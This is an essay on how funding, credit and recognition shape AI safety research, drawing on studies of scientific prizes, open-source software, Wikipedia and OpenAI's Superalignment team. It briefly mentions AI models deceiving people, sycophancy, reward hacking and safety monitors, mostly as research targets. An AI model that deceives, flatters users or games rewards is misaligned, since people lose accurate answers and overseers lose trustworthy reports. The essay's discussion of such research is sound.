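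Hiring research managers is a cheaper way to get the same effect. A good manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher, so funders could recruit people who have run research groups in other sciences.

Resolution admits it may make the shortage worse, since it is trying to hire the same experienced people as everyone else and doesn't currently plan to take researchers who need a lot of mentoring. Gillen's team does plan to hire interns and junior researchers later. Companies are also recruiting experienced outsiders. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. It also lists M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals that is not run by a company. M3 could ease the shortage if its graduates stay in the field.

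### What is scarce when AI does the research

AI may change which people are worth paying for. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents at Anthropic that worked as alignment researchers on small open models. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

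For failures like these, a funder may get more from computing power than from another salary, because the agents had a score to improve and could keep trying. Much safety research has no such score, so somebody has to decide which ideas are worth testing.

AI models are worse than people at judging safety research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it. The experts could be wrong, but nobody yet knows which of the proposals would have worked.

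This gap matters more when the ideas take more money or time to test. Suppose one proposal is worth 3 and the other 1, there is money for only one, and the experts' labels are correct. Choosing at random yields 2 on average, a judge who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 2.2, and one who is right 77 per cent of the time gets 2.54. A funder who can test both ideas for a few dollars hardly needs a judge, but the better judge is worth a lot if each test takes a team a year.

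Resolution is trying to make more kinds of research cheap. It wants AI systems to do mathematics as well as run experiments, because a proof or a failed prediction can rule out a bad idea early. It also hopes to collect examples of good researchers' judgement and train models on them. Its founders are not confident that this will work in time, and they warn that mistakes are very hard to catch in research that depends on judgement.

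Computing power and judgement also need to grow together. If one researcher can properly check ten automated projects a week, buying enough computing power for 50 leaves 40 unchecked. The next dollar should then pay for another person who can check them, or for a tool that makes checking faster. A team with three good reviewers and a long queue for chips has the opposite problem. Funders can find out which problem a team has by asking whether its projects are waiting for review or for chips.

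The people who can do this checking learned how over years of supervised research. If AI overtakes them within two years, paying to train more of them now is mostly a waste. If it takes ten years, a field that hired only senior people and spent the rest of its money on chips will run short of reviewers when it has the most work to review. Nobody knows which will happen, so it seems reasonable to keep paying for some junior places but spend more of the money on supervisors.

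## What credit has changed in academic science

Universities were rewarding researchers with prizes and authorship long before anyone funded AI safety, so there is a lot of evidence on the effects of credit, mostly from biology, mathematics and economics. This evidence needs careful reading because prize committees tend to honour good work in promising subjects, which would probably have grown anyway. The prize may only have changed who was famous for them.

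### Do topics grow after a prize?

In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked the prizes to 11,539 topics on which the winners had published at least ten papers. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had no linked prize but had grown in the same way, year by year, over the ten years before the prize.

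The prizewinning topics pulled ahead of the matched topics within a year of the prize. Ten years later they were producing 40 per cent more papers. They were attracting 37 per cent more newcomers, nearly half of whom were publishing for the first time, and 47 per cent more of the discipline's most-cited scientists. They also had 55 per cent more people who kept publishing on the topic.

Jin and colleagues report a statistical link between prizes and a topic's growth, and don't claim that the prizes caused it. Research grants don't seem to explain the growth, because among 2,853 topics with NIH funding, the number of grants stayed about the same after the prize. But a prize committee may know that a topic is about to grow quickly, perhaps because its members have seen unpublished results, and the topic's previous ten years of growth would not reveal that.

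Topics grew most after prizes for recent work, perhaps because a prize draws attention to a topic that few people knew about, or because new topics have more room to grow. About 40 per cent of the prizewinning topics did no better than the topics they were matched with.

Even if prizes do make a topic grow, they may do so by drawing people from other topics. Suppose two topics would each attract 100 newcomers, and a prize leads 16 people to choose the first instead of the second. The first now has 116 and the second 84, a lead of 38 per cent, although the discipline has gained nobody. In practice the losses would be spread over many topics, so comparing the prize topic with another probably exaggerates its growth by less than this. A safety prize would serve its purpose if those 16 people came from capability research, but not if they came from another branch of safety.

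Prize money seems to matter less than the recency of the work and a focus on one discipline. Jin and colleagues associate it with only about 2 per cent more growth in citations, which supports Austin Chen's view that people overrate the importance of the prize pot's size. A donor could therefore try a modest award for recent safety research, though it would take years to acquire the prestige of the prizes in this study, which include the Wolf Prize and the Turing Award. The benefits also built up slowly, with prizewinning topics only 17 to 30 per cent ahead after five years, depending on the measure.

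### What Fields Medallists did next

Every four years, the Fields Medal goes to two to four mathematicians under 40. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) compared 47 medallists with 43 contenders, who had won other major prizes and done highly cited work while young enough for the medal. Luck played some part in who won. According to an obituary, Oded Schramm would almost certainly have received a medal if he had been born about three weeks later.

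Medallists and contenders both published three or four papers a year until the medal. Afterwards the medallists' annual output fell by about 24 per cent compared with the contenders'. Their papers also got fewer citations on average, and they seem to have taken on slightly fewer students.

Many of the medallists had started to explore other fields. Before the medal, about 5 per cent of each group's papers were far from their usual fields. This later rose to 10 per cent for the contenders and 25 per cent for the medallists. Borjas and Doran estimate that a paper in an unfamiliar field took about a fifth of a year longer to write, enough to explain roughly half of the fall in output. Some of this work was extremely valuable. Stephen Smale, for example, won the medal for work in topology and went on to build the mathematical foundations of chaos theory.

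The Fields Medal gave winners the freedom to work on something else. A leading safety researcher who won a comparable prize might use that freedom to leave AI safety, and a mathematician might use it to enter the field. Jacob Tsimerman moved into AI safety within weeks of winning a Fields Medal, but he was already worried about AI, so the medal may only have made the move easier.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers 90 exceptional people in a subject that needs almost no equipment. In a laboratory science, a prize might bring in money for more research. Borjas and Doran also cite a study of a leading economics medal whose winners became more productive. Their comparison can't show how hard people work in the hope of winning, because the contenders were hoping to win too.

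### What it costs to come second

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. They upload each result to a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until about the time the paper comes out. The records therefore reveal cases where two teams finished the same structure without knowing about each other. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017 and compared the winning teams with those they scooped.

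Papers that lost the race to publish first got 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners and were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. They still received 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations on average, whereas the usual account of the priority rule gives the runner-up almost nothing. Losing hurt scientists more at the start of their careers. Their later work got 34 per cent fewer citations, compared with 16 per cent fewer for experienced scientists.

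Reputation mattered as well as speed. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one got 65 per cent of their combined citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46 per cent.

Winning was not random, so better teams may have won more often, though Hill and Stein adjusted for differences between the teams and found the outcome very hard to predict. A bigger limitation is that a protein has one correct structure, whereas two safety teams working on the same problem would probably produce different methods, and readers might want both.

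Scientists also overestimate the danger. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists what they expected and compared the answers with the records.

| | What scientists expected | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that another team publishes first after you submit | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing if that happens | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

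This mistake could make people careless. Suppose a paper would earn 100 citations if it came first, and another month of checking would add 10 percentage points to the risk of losing the race. A researcher who expects a 59 per cent penalty thinks she will lose about six citations on average by waiting, but the measured penalty implies a loss of about two. If the checks would improve the paper enough to earn four more citations, she is wrong to skip them. If the figures are similar in AI safety, telling young researchers the measured penalty would be a very inexpensive way to improve research there.

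These races are not evidence that someone who checks another team's safety method can expect 44 per cent of the credit, because both teams had finished before either published. A replication usually starts after the original has appeared, and Hill and Stein found that top journals rarely, if ever, accepted papers whose authors had lost the race before submitting them. Some journals now offer a grace period for papers that came second. This helps a team already working on the problem, but a researcher who sets out to repeat a published result needs a journal or conference that wants replications.

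### When the most important work is the most rushed

If more credit attracts more researchers to a problem, each of them faces more competition. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein used the same database to test whether that competition makes the work worse. From what scientists knew before starting, they predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

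The promising structures were 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished them more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, that is a drop from the middle to about the 24th percentile. Quality here means how well a structure fits the experimental data, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the paper.

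Quality may be lower on important proteins because they are harder to work on. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, government-funded teams whose job is to fill gaps in the database and who care less about publishing first. The quality of these groups' work fell less on promising structures than other teams' did, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation.

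They also ran a survey experiment with researchers from several sciences. Those led to think a project was very competitive chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks. People may not behave exactly as they say in a survey, but the answers suggest the problem isn't confined to protein research.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, which has cost an estimated $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

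In safety research, a large prize for detecting deception in AI models might attract many more people but also make each of them hurry. Bad work would be harder to spot than in structural biology, because most safety papers have no objective quality score. It could also do harm before anyone corrected it, if a company released a model because a hastily tested monitor seemed to work.

The structural genomics groups suggest one remedy, paying some people a salary for careful work without making their careers depend on being first. A government institute or a nonprofit could employ a team to repeat important safety results. Its members would need a sympathetic employer, though, because they may publish too little to satisfy a university that counts papers. Only about 20 per cent of the structures from structural genomics groups ever appeared in a journal article, compared with more than 80 per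 cent of those from other groups.

### How much credit coauthors get

Michael Bikard, Fiona Murray and Joshua Gans studied 661 MIT faculty scientists over three decades. Gans and Murray (2016) explain in *Scientific Teamwork* that if coauthors had divided the credit equally, these scientists would on average have lost by joining any team of more than three. Yet they kept joining large teams. Their choices made most sense if each of *n* authors received 1/√*n* of the credit for a paper.

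| Number of authors | Each author's share if they divide the credit equally | Each author's share under the 1/√*n* rule | Total credit under the 1/√*n* rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 141% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 200% |
| 9 | 11% | 33% | 300% |

Under this rule, if two people write a paper worth 1.5 times as much as a solo paper, each gets slightly more credit than they would have got alone. Adding a friend who did no work would leave each of them with less than they would have got alone, so they have some reason to refuse. The 2025 paper on monitoring AI models' reasoning has 41 authors. If the rule held for a group that large, each would get about 16 per cent of the credit a sole author would get.

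The study did not observe credit directly and had no separate comparison group. Its credit rule is an estimate that assumes scientists choose projects to get as much credit as they can for their effort. If some join large teams because they like the people, the estimate would overstate the credit for collaborating. But if it is roughly right, scientists already get ample credit for joint work, and funders who want companies and outsiders to write safety papers together should worry more about access to models than about a bonus for joint authorship.

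Coauthors don't all benefit equally. *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work* (Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues, 2020) examines 613 economists who came up for tenure at 35 leading American universities between 1985 and 2014. Among those who wrote mostly alone, men and women with papers of similar quality had similar chances of tenure. But each additional joint paper was associated with a 7.4 per cent rise in a man's chance of tenure and a 4.7 per cent rise in a woman's. The gap was much smaller for women who wrote with other women.

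A list of publications doesn't show who did the work, so the women might have contributed less to their joint papers. Sarsons and colleagues tested this with two experiments. In one, participants saw only the combined quiz score of a man and a woman, and predicted how each would do in future. When the quiz was on a subject associated with men, participants expected the woman to do worse. The experiment strengthens the case that women get less credit when nobody can see who did what, although judging a quiz score is much simpler than judging a research career.

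*Women are credited less in science than men* (Ross, Glennon and colleagues, 2022) used university payroll records to identify everyone who worked in 9,778 research teams. Women were 13 per cent less likely than men to be named on any given article from their team, after adjusting for factors such as job title and time worked. The records show who was employed on a team but not who contributed to each article, so part of the gap could reflect differences in the work people did.

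If safety research gave credit as economics does, a joint paper would benefit a woman's career about a third less than a man's, and so would give women less reason to enter the field. Contributor statements should help if the people who hire and promote researchers read them.

### More safety papers at AI conferences

Safety research has become much more common at academic conferences. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety's share rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. The conferences nearly tripled in size over that period, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 to about 1,290. The number of other papers grew by about 12,000.

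Supporters of credit would welcome this growth, but it doesn't show that credit caused it. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review that also found rising numbers of safety papers since 2016, attributes part of the increase to the spread of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. Academics may also have responded to new grants, better job prospects or worrying news. A count of papers can't separate these motives or show how many authors were new to safety.

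The classification may exaggerate the change. Silva defines safety research as work on highly capable systems and puts robustness research on narrower systems in another category. There were few highly capable systems to study in 2020, so a researcher who has always tested models for weaknesses could have moved into the safety category just by switching to a newer model. The language model also classified papers from their titles and abstracts alone, so researchers could have moved into the category by describing the same work differently.

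Silva criticises what the field has chosen to study. About 94 per cent of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, and only 11 per cent mention direct harms to society, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Automated tests are quick to run and easy for reviewers to compare, so a race to publish would tend to favour them. But automated tests are also normal throughout machine learning, and a paper about a model's inner workings may have no reason to discuss society.

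Citations to safety research go disproportionately to companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six leading American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the universities. For generative AI research overall, the companies averaged about 78 citations per paper and the universities about 22.

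An academic who wants recognition for her safety work might conclude that she should join a company. She would then change employers without changing fields, and universities would have one fewer person to train students. She might also gain fewer citations than she expected. Average citation counts don't show how much she would gain by moving, because companies have models that outsiders can't study and hire people who already write influential papers.

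Conferences could test the effect of credit more directly. They could compare papers that narrowly won a safety award with those that narrowly missed, as Howell did with energy grants, and see whether the winning papers' topics attracted more people from outside safety. A conference could also reserve places for replications in randomly chosen subject areas and see whether more people in those areas started checking each other's results.

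## What recognition has changed in open-source software and Wikipedia

Volunteers write nearly all of Wikipedia and much of the world's open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. Their work is a public good, and the websites they use keep a dated record of almost everything they contribute. Researchers can therefore compare what people did before and after receiving a reward, which outsiders can rarely do at an AI company.

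### Programming to impress an employer

In 2002 the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole considered why skilled programmers give their work away. Some need the program themselves or enjoy writing it, but Lerner and Tirole thought career concerns mattered too. Open code lets strangers see what a programmer wrote, how hard the problem was and how cleverly she solved it. She has more reason to contribute when more people will see her work and when it reveals more about her talent.

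Hann, Roberts and colleagues (2008), in *Economic Returns to Open Source Participation*, tested this idea on contributors to Apache, a group of projects best known for web-server software. Contributors whose work impresses the existing members can be promoted to committer, and later join the committee that manages a project. The researchers collected pay data for 147 people in the United States between 1999 and 2002 and compared each person's pay across years, so lasting differences between people, such as intelligence, could not affect the result.

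Contributors' pay rose with their rank, but the amount of code they contributed made almost no difference. Committers earned about 14 per cent more than they would have with no rank, and people on a management committee or above about 29 per cent more. *All Are Not Equal* (Hann, Roberts and Slaughter, 2013) followed Apache programmers for six years and put the gain in pay from rank at up to 18 per cent.

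Employers could read this code, but they seem to have relied on other programmers to judge it. Programmers whose skills were improving may also have won promotion at Apache and a pay rise at work in the same year, without either causing the other. If rank does help, safety researchers might benefit from a similar system, such as a title that experienced colleagues award for careful reviewing. Publishing code may do little for a graduate's career if the people hiring her can't judge it.

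In *Career Concerns As Public Good*, Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024) studied when people contribute, using data on 22,896 users of GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, who had moved to another city. About a third changed employer at the same time. If programmers contribute partly to get hired, the job changers should have contributed more than the other movers before the move, but not after it.

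In the 15 months before moving, job changers made about 12 per cent more commits (batches of changes to code) to projects they ran alone, compared with the other movers. The difference was largest 10 to 14 months before the move, at up to 25 per cent, when people were probably preparing to apply. After the move, they contributed about 8 per cent less than before the job search, again compared with the other movers.

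Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck calculate that job searches account for nearly 5 per cent of all open-source activity, if people change jobs every three years. That figure leaves out the drop in activity afterwards. If the drop lasts ten months, the net gain is under 3 per cent.

The type of work suggests that many people about to leave a job were trying to impress employers, though some may simply have had more spare time. The increase was largest in the best-paid programming languages. Most of the extra work went into projects that no other user had bookmarked or copied. Some of these were websites displaying earlier work, which could be useful to look at even if nobody wanted the code.

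A graduate who builds a test for reward hacking to get hired has similar incentives. She will probably pick a topic that recruiters recognise, work alone so the credit is clearly hers, and stop updating the test once she has a job. The test may still be useful, and the job changers in the study included people who had not contributed before, so job hunting can bring in newcomers. But a funder who counted public safety projects would overestimate how many people had entered the field permanently. Employers also decide which skills are worth showing. If frontier companies mostly hired people who could make training cheaper, students would publish code for that.

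People who changed jobs to join the five biggest technology companies showed no clear increase, perhaps because their credentials were already strong. The same may be true of people who join frontier AI companies.

Visible work can also help large employers find staff at other organisations. In 2016 GitHub let users show their contributions more accurately. *Big Data and Bigger Firms* (Gupta, Nishesh and Simintzi, 2025) reports that more active contributors then became more likely to move to large firms, mostly from small ones. The increase was 5.2 per cent for each standard deviation in contributions. A safety nonprofit that encourages its staff to publish everything may be helping AI companies find them.

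### An edelweiss for new editors

Most Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, so an award there doesn't help their careers. Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, used this to test the effect of recognition alone.

Every month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus screened new editors of the German-language Wikipedia to remove vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts, then picked 150 of the rest at random to receive an award. Each winner received a picture of an edelweiss and a place on a public list, and well-known editors lent their names to the award. The experiment covered 4,007 people. The table shows how many of them made at least one edit in each period.

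| Period after the award | Winners | Other new editors |
|---|---|---|
| First month | 42% | 35% |
| First quarter | 52% | 47% |
| Second quarter | 34% | 31% |
| Third quarter | 27% | 24% |
| Fourth quarter | 26% | 23% |
| Fifth quarter | 21% | 20% |

For every 150 awards, Wikipedia had about ten more active editors in the first month and four or five more in the fourth quarter, which is a good result for an award that is only a picture of a flower. The difference in the fifth quarter is small enough to be due to chance, so the effect lasted about a year. Experienced editors also gave some winners a second or third award within six months, which may have helped to keep those winners active.

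The extra activity was partly writing and partly discussion, and Wikipedia needs both. In the first month, 36 per cent of winners edited an article, compared with 32 per cent of the others, and 19 per cent took part in discussions, compared with 13 per cent. One winner wrote that they had meant to make only a few corrections but were now working on their first article.

Because the winners were chosen at random, this is much stronger evidence that recognition changes behaviour than the growth of scientific topics after prizes. But everyone in the experiment had already started editing, so it shows that an award can keep people without showing whether it can attract new ones. Writing another safety paper also takes many months, while making another edit takes a few minutes. A short public note from respected researchers to people who have just published their first safety paper would still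 take little enough effort to be worth trying.

Testing whether such a note works would be harder in AI safety than it was on Wikipedia, because Gallus relied on the other new editors not knowing that the award existed. AI safety is a small field, so people who didn't get a note would soon hear about it, and some might be discouraged.

### When GitHub removed its streak counters

On 19 May 2016, GitHub removed without warning the profile counter that showed how many days in a row a user had contributed. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, reconstructed the streaks of 433,138 programmers from the public record to see what changed.

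Long streaks became much less common after the counter was removed. Of the streaks that began in early 2016 and reached 14 days, 4.4 per cent went on to pass 100 days, compared with 2.0 per cent for those that began a year later. The counter had therefore been a powerful incentive to do something every day, and the effect of removing it was still visible a year on.

It is less clear that the counter had led programmers to do much useful work. During streaks of at least 60 days, programmers made exactly one contribution on 36 per cent of days before the change and 32 per cent afterwards. Some had apparently been making a token contribution each day to keep their streak going. Weekends still accounted for about 22 per cent of all contributions, although programmers with long streaks cut back on weekend work slightly more than others did. Moldon and colleagues did not measure whether the software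 got better or worse. GitHub's other changes to profiles that year could also explain part of the difference.

GitHub has since added badges for achievements. According to *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* (2023), introducing them had no effect, except for one badge that reflects a user's number of followers. Programmers liked the idea but thought the badges had no clear purpose and hardly reflected their abilities. Wikipedia's edelweiss may have worked better because it seemed to come from experienced editors who had noticed the winner's work, although winners were chosen at random.

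A university that displayed a running count of each researcher's safety papers would probably get more papers, but some would come from researchers splitting one study into several.

### More work or different work

GitHub Sponsors, which began in May 2019, lets people and companies give money to programmers. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared programmers who signed up with a random group who did not, then compared those who signed up and found a sponsor with those who signed up but didn't find one.

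| Type of work | Change after the launch among people who signed up | Change after a first sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Starting new projects | 54% more | 16% less |
| Reporting problems in code | Over 50% more | Less |
| Changing code | Over 50% more | No clear change |

The prospect of money seems to have increased every kind of work, and the increase in new projects lasted at least 20 months. But the 54 per cent figure is probably too high. Conti and colleagues could not see when anyone signed up, so they compared everyone's work before and after the launch in 2019. A programmer who became busier in 2020 for unrelated reasons, and therefore signed up in 2021, would look like someone who had responded to the programme.

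Only about a third of those who signed up had found a sponsor by June 2022. Those with sponsors started more projects in the first month of sponsorship and then fewer for the rest of the year that Conti and colleagues tracked. Taken at face value, the two estimates mean that someone who would otherwise have started 10 projects starts about 15 after signing up and about 13 once a sponsor pays.

Conti and colleagues suspect that payment made the work feel less enjoyable. NBER's *Open-Source Software Creators* (2024), a summary of the study, adds that people may prefer creating software freely to producing it for a funder. The number of new projects doesn't seem to have declined because the payments were too small. GitHub at first matched up to $5,000 of a programmer's sponsorship in the first year, and the number did not fall further when the matching ended.

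But sponsors often get priority help with a program they already use. A programmer who spends her time on their requests will write as much code as before but start fewer new projects, even if she enjoys the work just as much. Medappa, Tunc and Li found that sponsorship increased maintenance, such as fixing and updating existing software, but had little effect on the creation of new software. The two studies differ on whether new projects declined, but sponsorship did not increase them in either study.

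A funder who pays a researcher to maintain a widely used safety test should therefore not be disappointed if she publishes fewer new tests. Maintaining the old one may be worth more, though it will look like a drop in output to anyone counting papers.

These studies follow the people who got the money, so they don't show how it affected unpaid volunteers on the same projects. If a project pays one of its four volunteers to work 20 extra hours a week, and the other three each work 3 fewer hours because they resent it or leave the dull jobs to her, the project gains only 11 hours a week. Paid and unpaid contributors may also want different things. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck cite research in which payment raised contributors' status but was associated with their having less personal use for the software.

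### Who pays for maintenance

Many companies employ people to work on open-source software. Slides from the *Software Developer Diversity and Inclusion (SDDI) Workshop* cite a 2017 GitHub survey in which 23 per cent of respondents said that contributing to open source was part of their job. The slides also list projects with heavy company involvement, including Google's Go, Facebook's React and Apple's Swift.

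A company that employs most of an open-source project's maintainers can steer the project without giving anyone else orders, because maintainers decide which changes to accept and what to work on next. They can start with what the company's products need while a competitor's request waits. Outsiders who dislike the result can copy the code and develop their own version, which limits the company's power, but then they have to maintain that version themselves.

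Companies and the public often want the same work done. Eric Allman wrote Sendmail, a program that once handled most of the world's email, and in 1997 set up a company to sell additions to it. The company employed two engineers to work almost full time on the free version. Presumably it paid for this work because few people would buy additions to a program that had stopped working well.

Shared maintenance is harder to fund than a feature that one company wants. For example, 1,000 companies might use the same open-source code. If a new feature costs $50,000 and is worth $80,000 to one of them, that company will pay for it. Checking the old code for security flaws might also cost $50,000. It would be worth $500 to each company, or $500,000 in total, but none of them would pay for it alone. Quadratic funding could help because it favours projects with many small supporters.

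Maintenance tends to earn less recognition, so reputation doesn't make up for the missing money. Lerner and Tirole expected programmers to gain more credit for work their peers would admire than for writing documentation or helping ordinary users. Supporters of the programming language Perl tried to set up an institute to get documentation and other unglamorous jobs done, but failed.

In *$100 million for open source*, GitHub celebrates that sum as a milestone. The money helps the programmers who receive it, but it is very little for open source as a whole. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck cite an estimate that US investment in open-source software was worth about $37 billion in 2019 alone.

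AI has given maintainers more work. Community Data Science Collective's *Science of Community Dialogue* describes a 2025 talk by Kaylea Champion about plausible but misleading security reports written by AI. Experts have to read each one in case it is right, and they don't want to drive away newcomers who report real problems. If 100 reports take half an hour each and two describe real flaws, experts do 25 hours of reading for each real flaw they find. Better AI models may write fewer false reports, but someone still has to check the true ones and fix the code.

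### How AI safety research differs

Some safety work is much like open-source software development. Anyone can download the code for a public test such as Cybench or AgentDojo, run it and suggest improvements. These tests also need maintenance, because they become less useful once most models pass them or if their answers end up in the models' training data. Researchers get more credit for publishing a new test than for updating an old one, so a fund could help by paying maintainers for several years.

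Other safety research is much more expensive. A programmer can contribute to many open-source projects with a laptop and a free evening, but some safety experiments need chips or access to models, which recognition doesn't provide.

If a web server crashes whenever two people visit at once, other programmers can see the fault and reject the change that caused it. Safety results are harder to check, so colleagues who award ranks for safety work would make more mistakes than Apache's members do, and might need years to discover those mistakes.

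Apache's members could promote a programmer regardless of her employer's opinion, and could continue developing her code if she left. When a researcher's work at a frontier company is secret, outsiders can neither promote her for it nor continue it. Her company could reduce the problem by publishing the code for a safety test while keeping the model private. Other researchers could then judge how well she had designed the test and use it on their own models, but they would still have to trust the company's report of how its model performed.

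## What has happened to safety teams inside AI companies

A company can end a safety project even if its researchers care about it, their colleagues admire it and outsiders would fund it. Changes of direction at OpenAI and Anthropic have affected both companies' safety teams, and some of the researchers have publicly described what followed.

Case histories are limited evidence, since there are only a few and most became public because somebody resigned or complained to a journalist. If ten teams ask for more computing power and eight get it, newspapers will write about the other two. The cases can therefore show that a company is able to override its researchers, but not how often companies do so.

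### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by that July. OpenAI closed the team in May 2024.

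In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team, who all said it never got close to the promised share. Its chips came from the ordinary company budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. The team could ask for more between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused. It published experiments on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

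A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. It is unclear whether that broke the promise, because OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20 per cent. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI was still on schedule when it closed the team. If it had promised a fixed number of chips each quarter, any shortfall would have been clear within months.

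Leike resigned that May after disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024). He said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and replied that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They put much more weight on testing models in development than on theories about how to make future ones safe.

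Office politics may also have played a part. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, and never returned to work after Altman got his job back. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting chips then got worse, because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its budget. Another said the trouble had been there from the start. If the five are right, the team's resources depended on Sutskever's standing with Altman, which no prize or grant could have repaired.

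*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's current chief scientist, gives some support to both sides. Pachocki argues that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how AI systems apply their training to new situations. Testing whether alignment methods work is therefore arguably more important than the methods themselves, which is close to what Altman and Brockman said in 2024. But Pachocki also thinks no company has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. OpenAI had given the Superalignment team until 2027 to solve a harder version of that problem.

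### Where the researchers went

The researchers still wanted to work on safety after their team ended. Leike joined Anthropic, and John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, followed in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, according to Fortune (2024). Schulman left about six months later for Thinking Machines Lab. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence.

OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit that April, that about 30 people there had worked on the risks of AGI and only about 16 were left by August. This is a rough count by a critic of the company, and it excludes people who worked on the safety of current models. Kokotajlo also said that some of those who stayed had joined teams that let them continue similar projects, so closing the team probably ended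 less research than the headlines suggested.

An outside funder could have offered the team's members jobs, though it couldn't have kept the team open. Employing 25 researchers at $500,000 each would cost $12.5 million a year, excluding computing costs, which is a little over 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. But the team's members would have lost access to OpenAI's unreleased models, which may be one reason well-known researchers tend to leave for a rival company instead.

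### What it costs to leave and to complain

Equity is another reason. AI companies commonly grant employees shares that vest (become theirs) gradually, often over four years. Employees who leave lose their unvested shares.

Suppose a company grants a researcher $2 million in shares over four years, and after 18 months it cancels the project she joined for. She has vested $750,000 and would give up $1.25 million by leaving. If the shares have doubled in value since she joined, she would give up $2.5 million, so leaving costs most when the company is doing well. A rival company can make up the loss with its own shares, but a nonprofit can't. Unvested equity therefore makes people who are unhappy at one AI company more likely to move to another than to a nonprofit.

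Until 2024, OpenAI also put vested shares at risk. Kahn reports that departing employees had to sign an agreement that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticised it publicly or even acknowledged that the clause existed. OpenAI told staff that anyone who refused to sign would lose the equity too. The researcher in the example would have lost $1.25 million by leaving quietly, and could have lost the whole $2 million if they also criticised OpenAI publicly.

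After the news site Vox revealed these terms in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was changing the paperwork. OpenAI dropped the terms that year. Even when they are not enforced, such terms can discourage people from speaking openly. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their vested equity or both. Newspapers may prefer stories of conflict, but terms like these also kept some conflicts from being reported.

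### Who decides what researchers can publish

Researchers who stay need their employer's permission to publish. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025. TechBriefly reports that he described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and promoting the company in a farewell message to colleagues. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company considered rigorous debate about AI's risks crucial and was proud of its safety record.

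Some review before publication is sensible, since a paper might show attackers how to defeat a safeguard. But a company can use the same review to hold back a result that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which reason applied. Review also makes it harder for researchers to leave, because confidentiality agreements usually stop them from describing unpublished work to their next employer.

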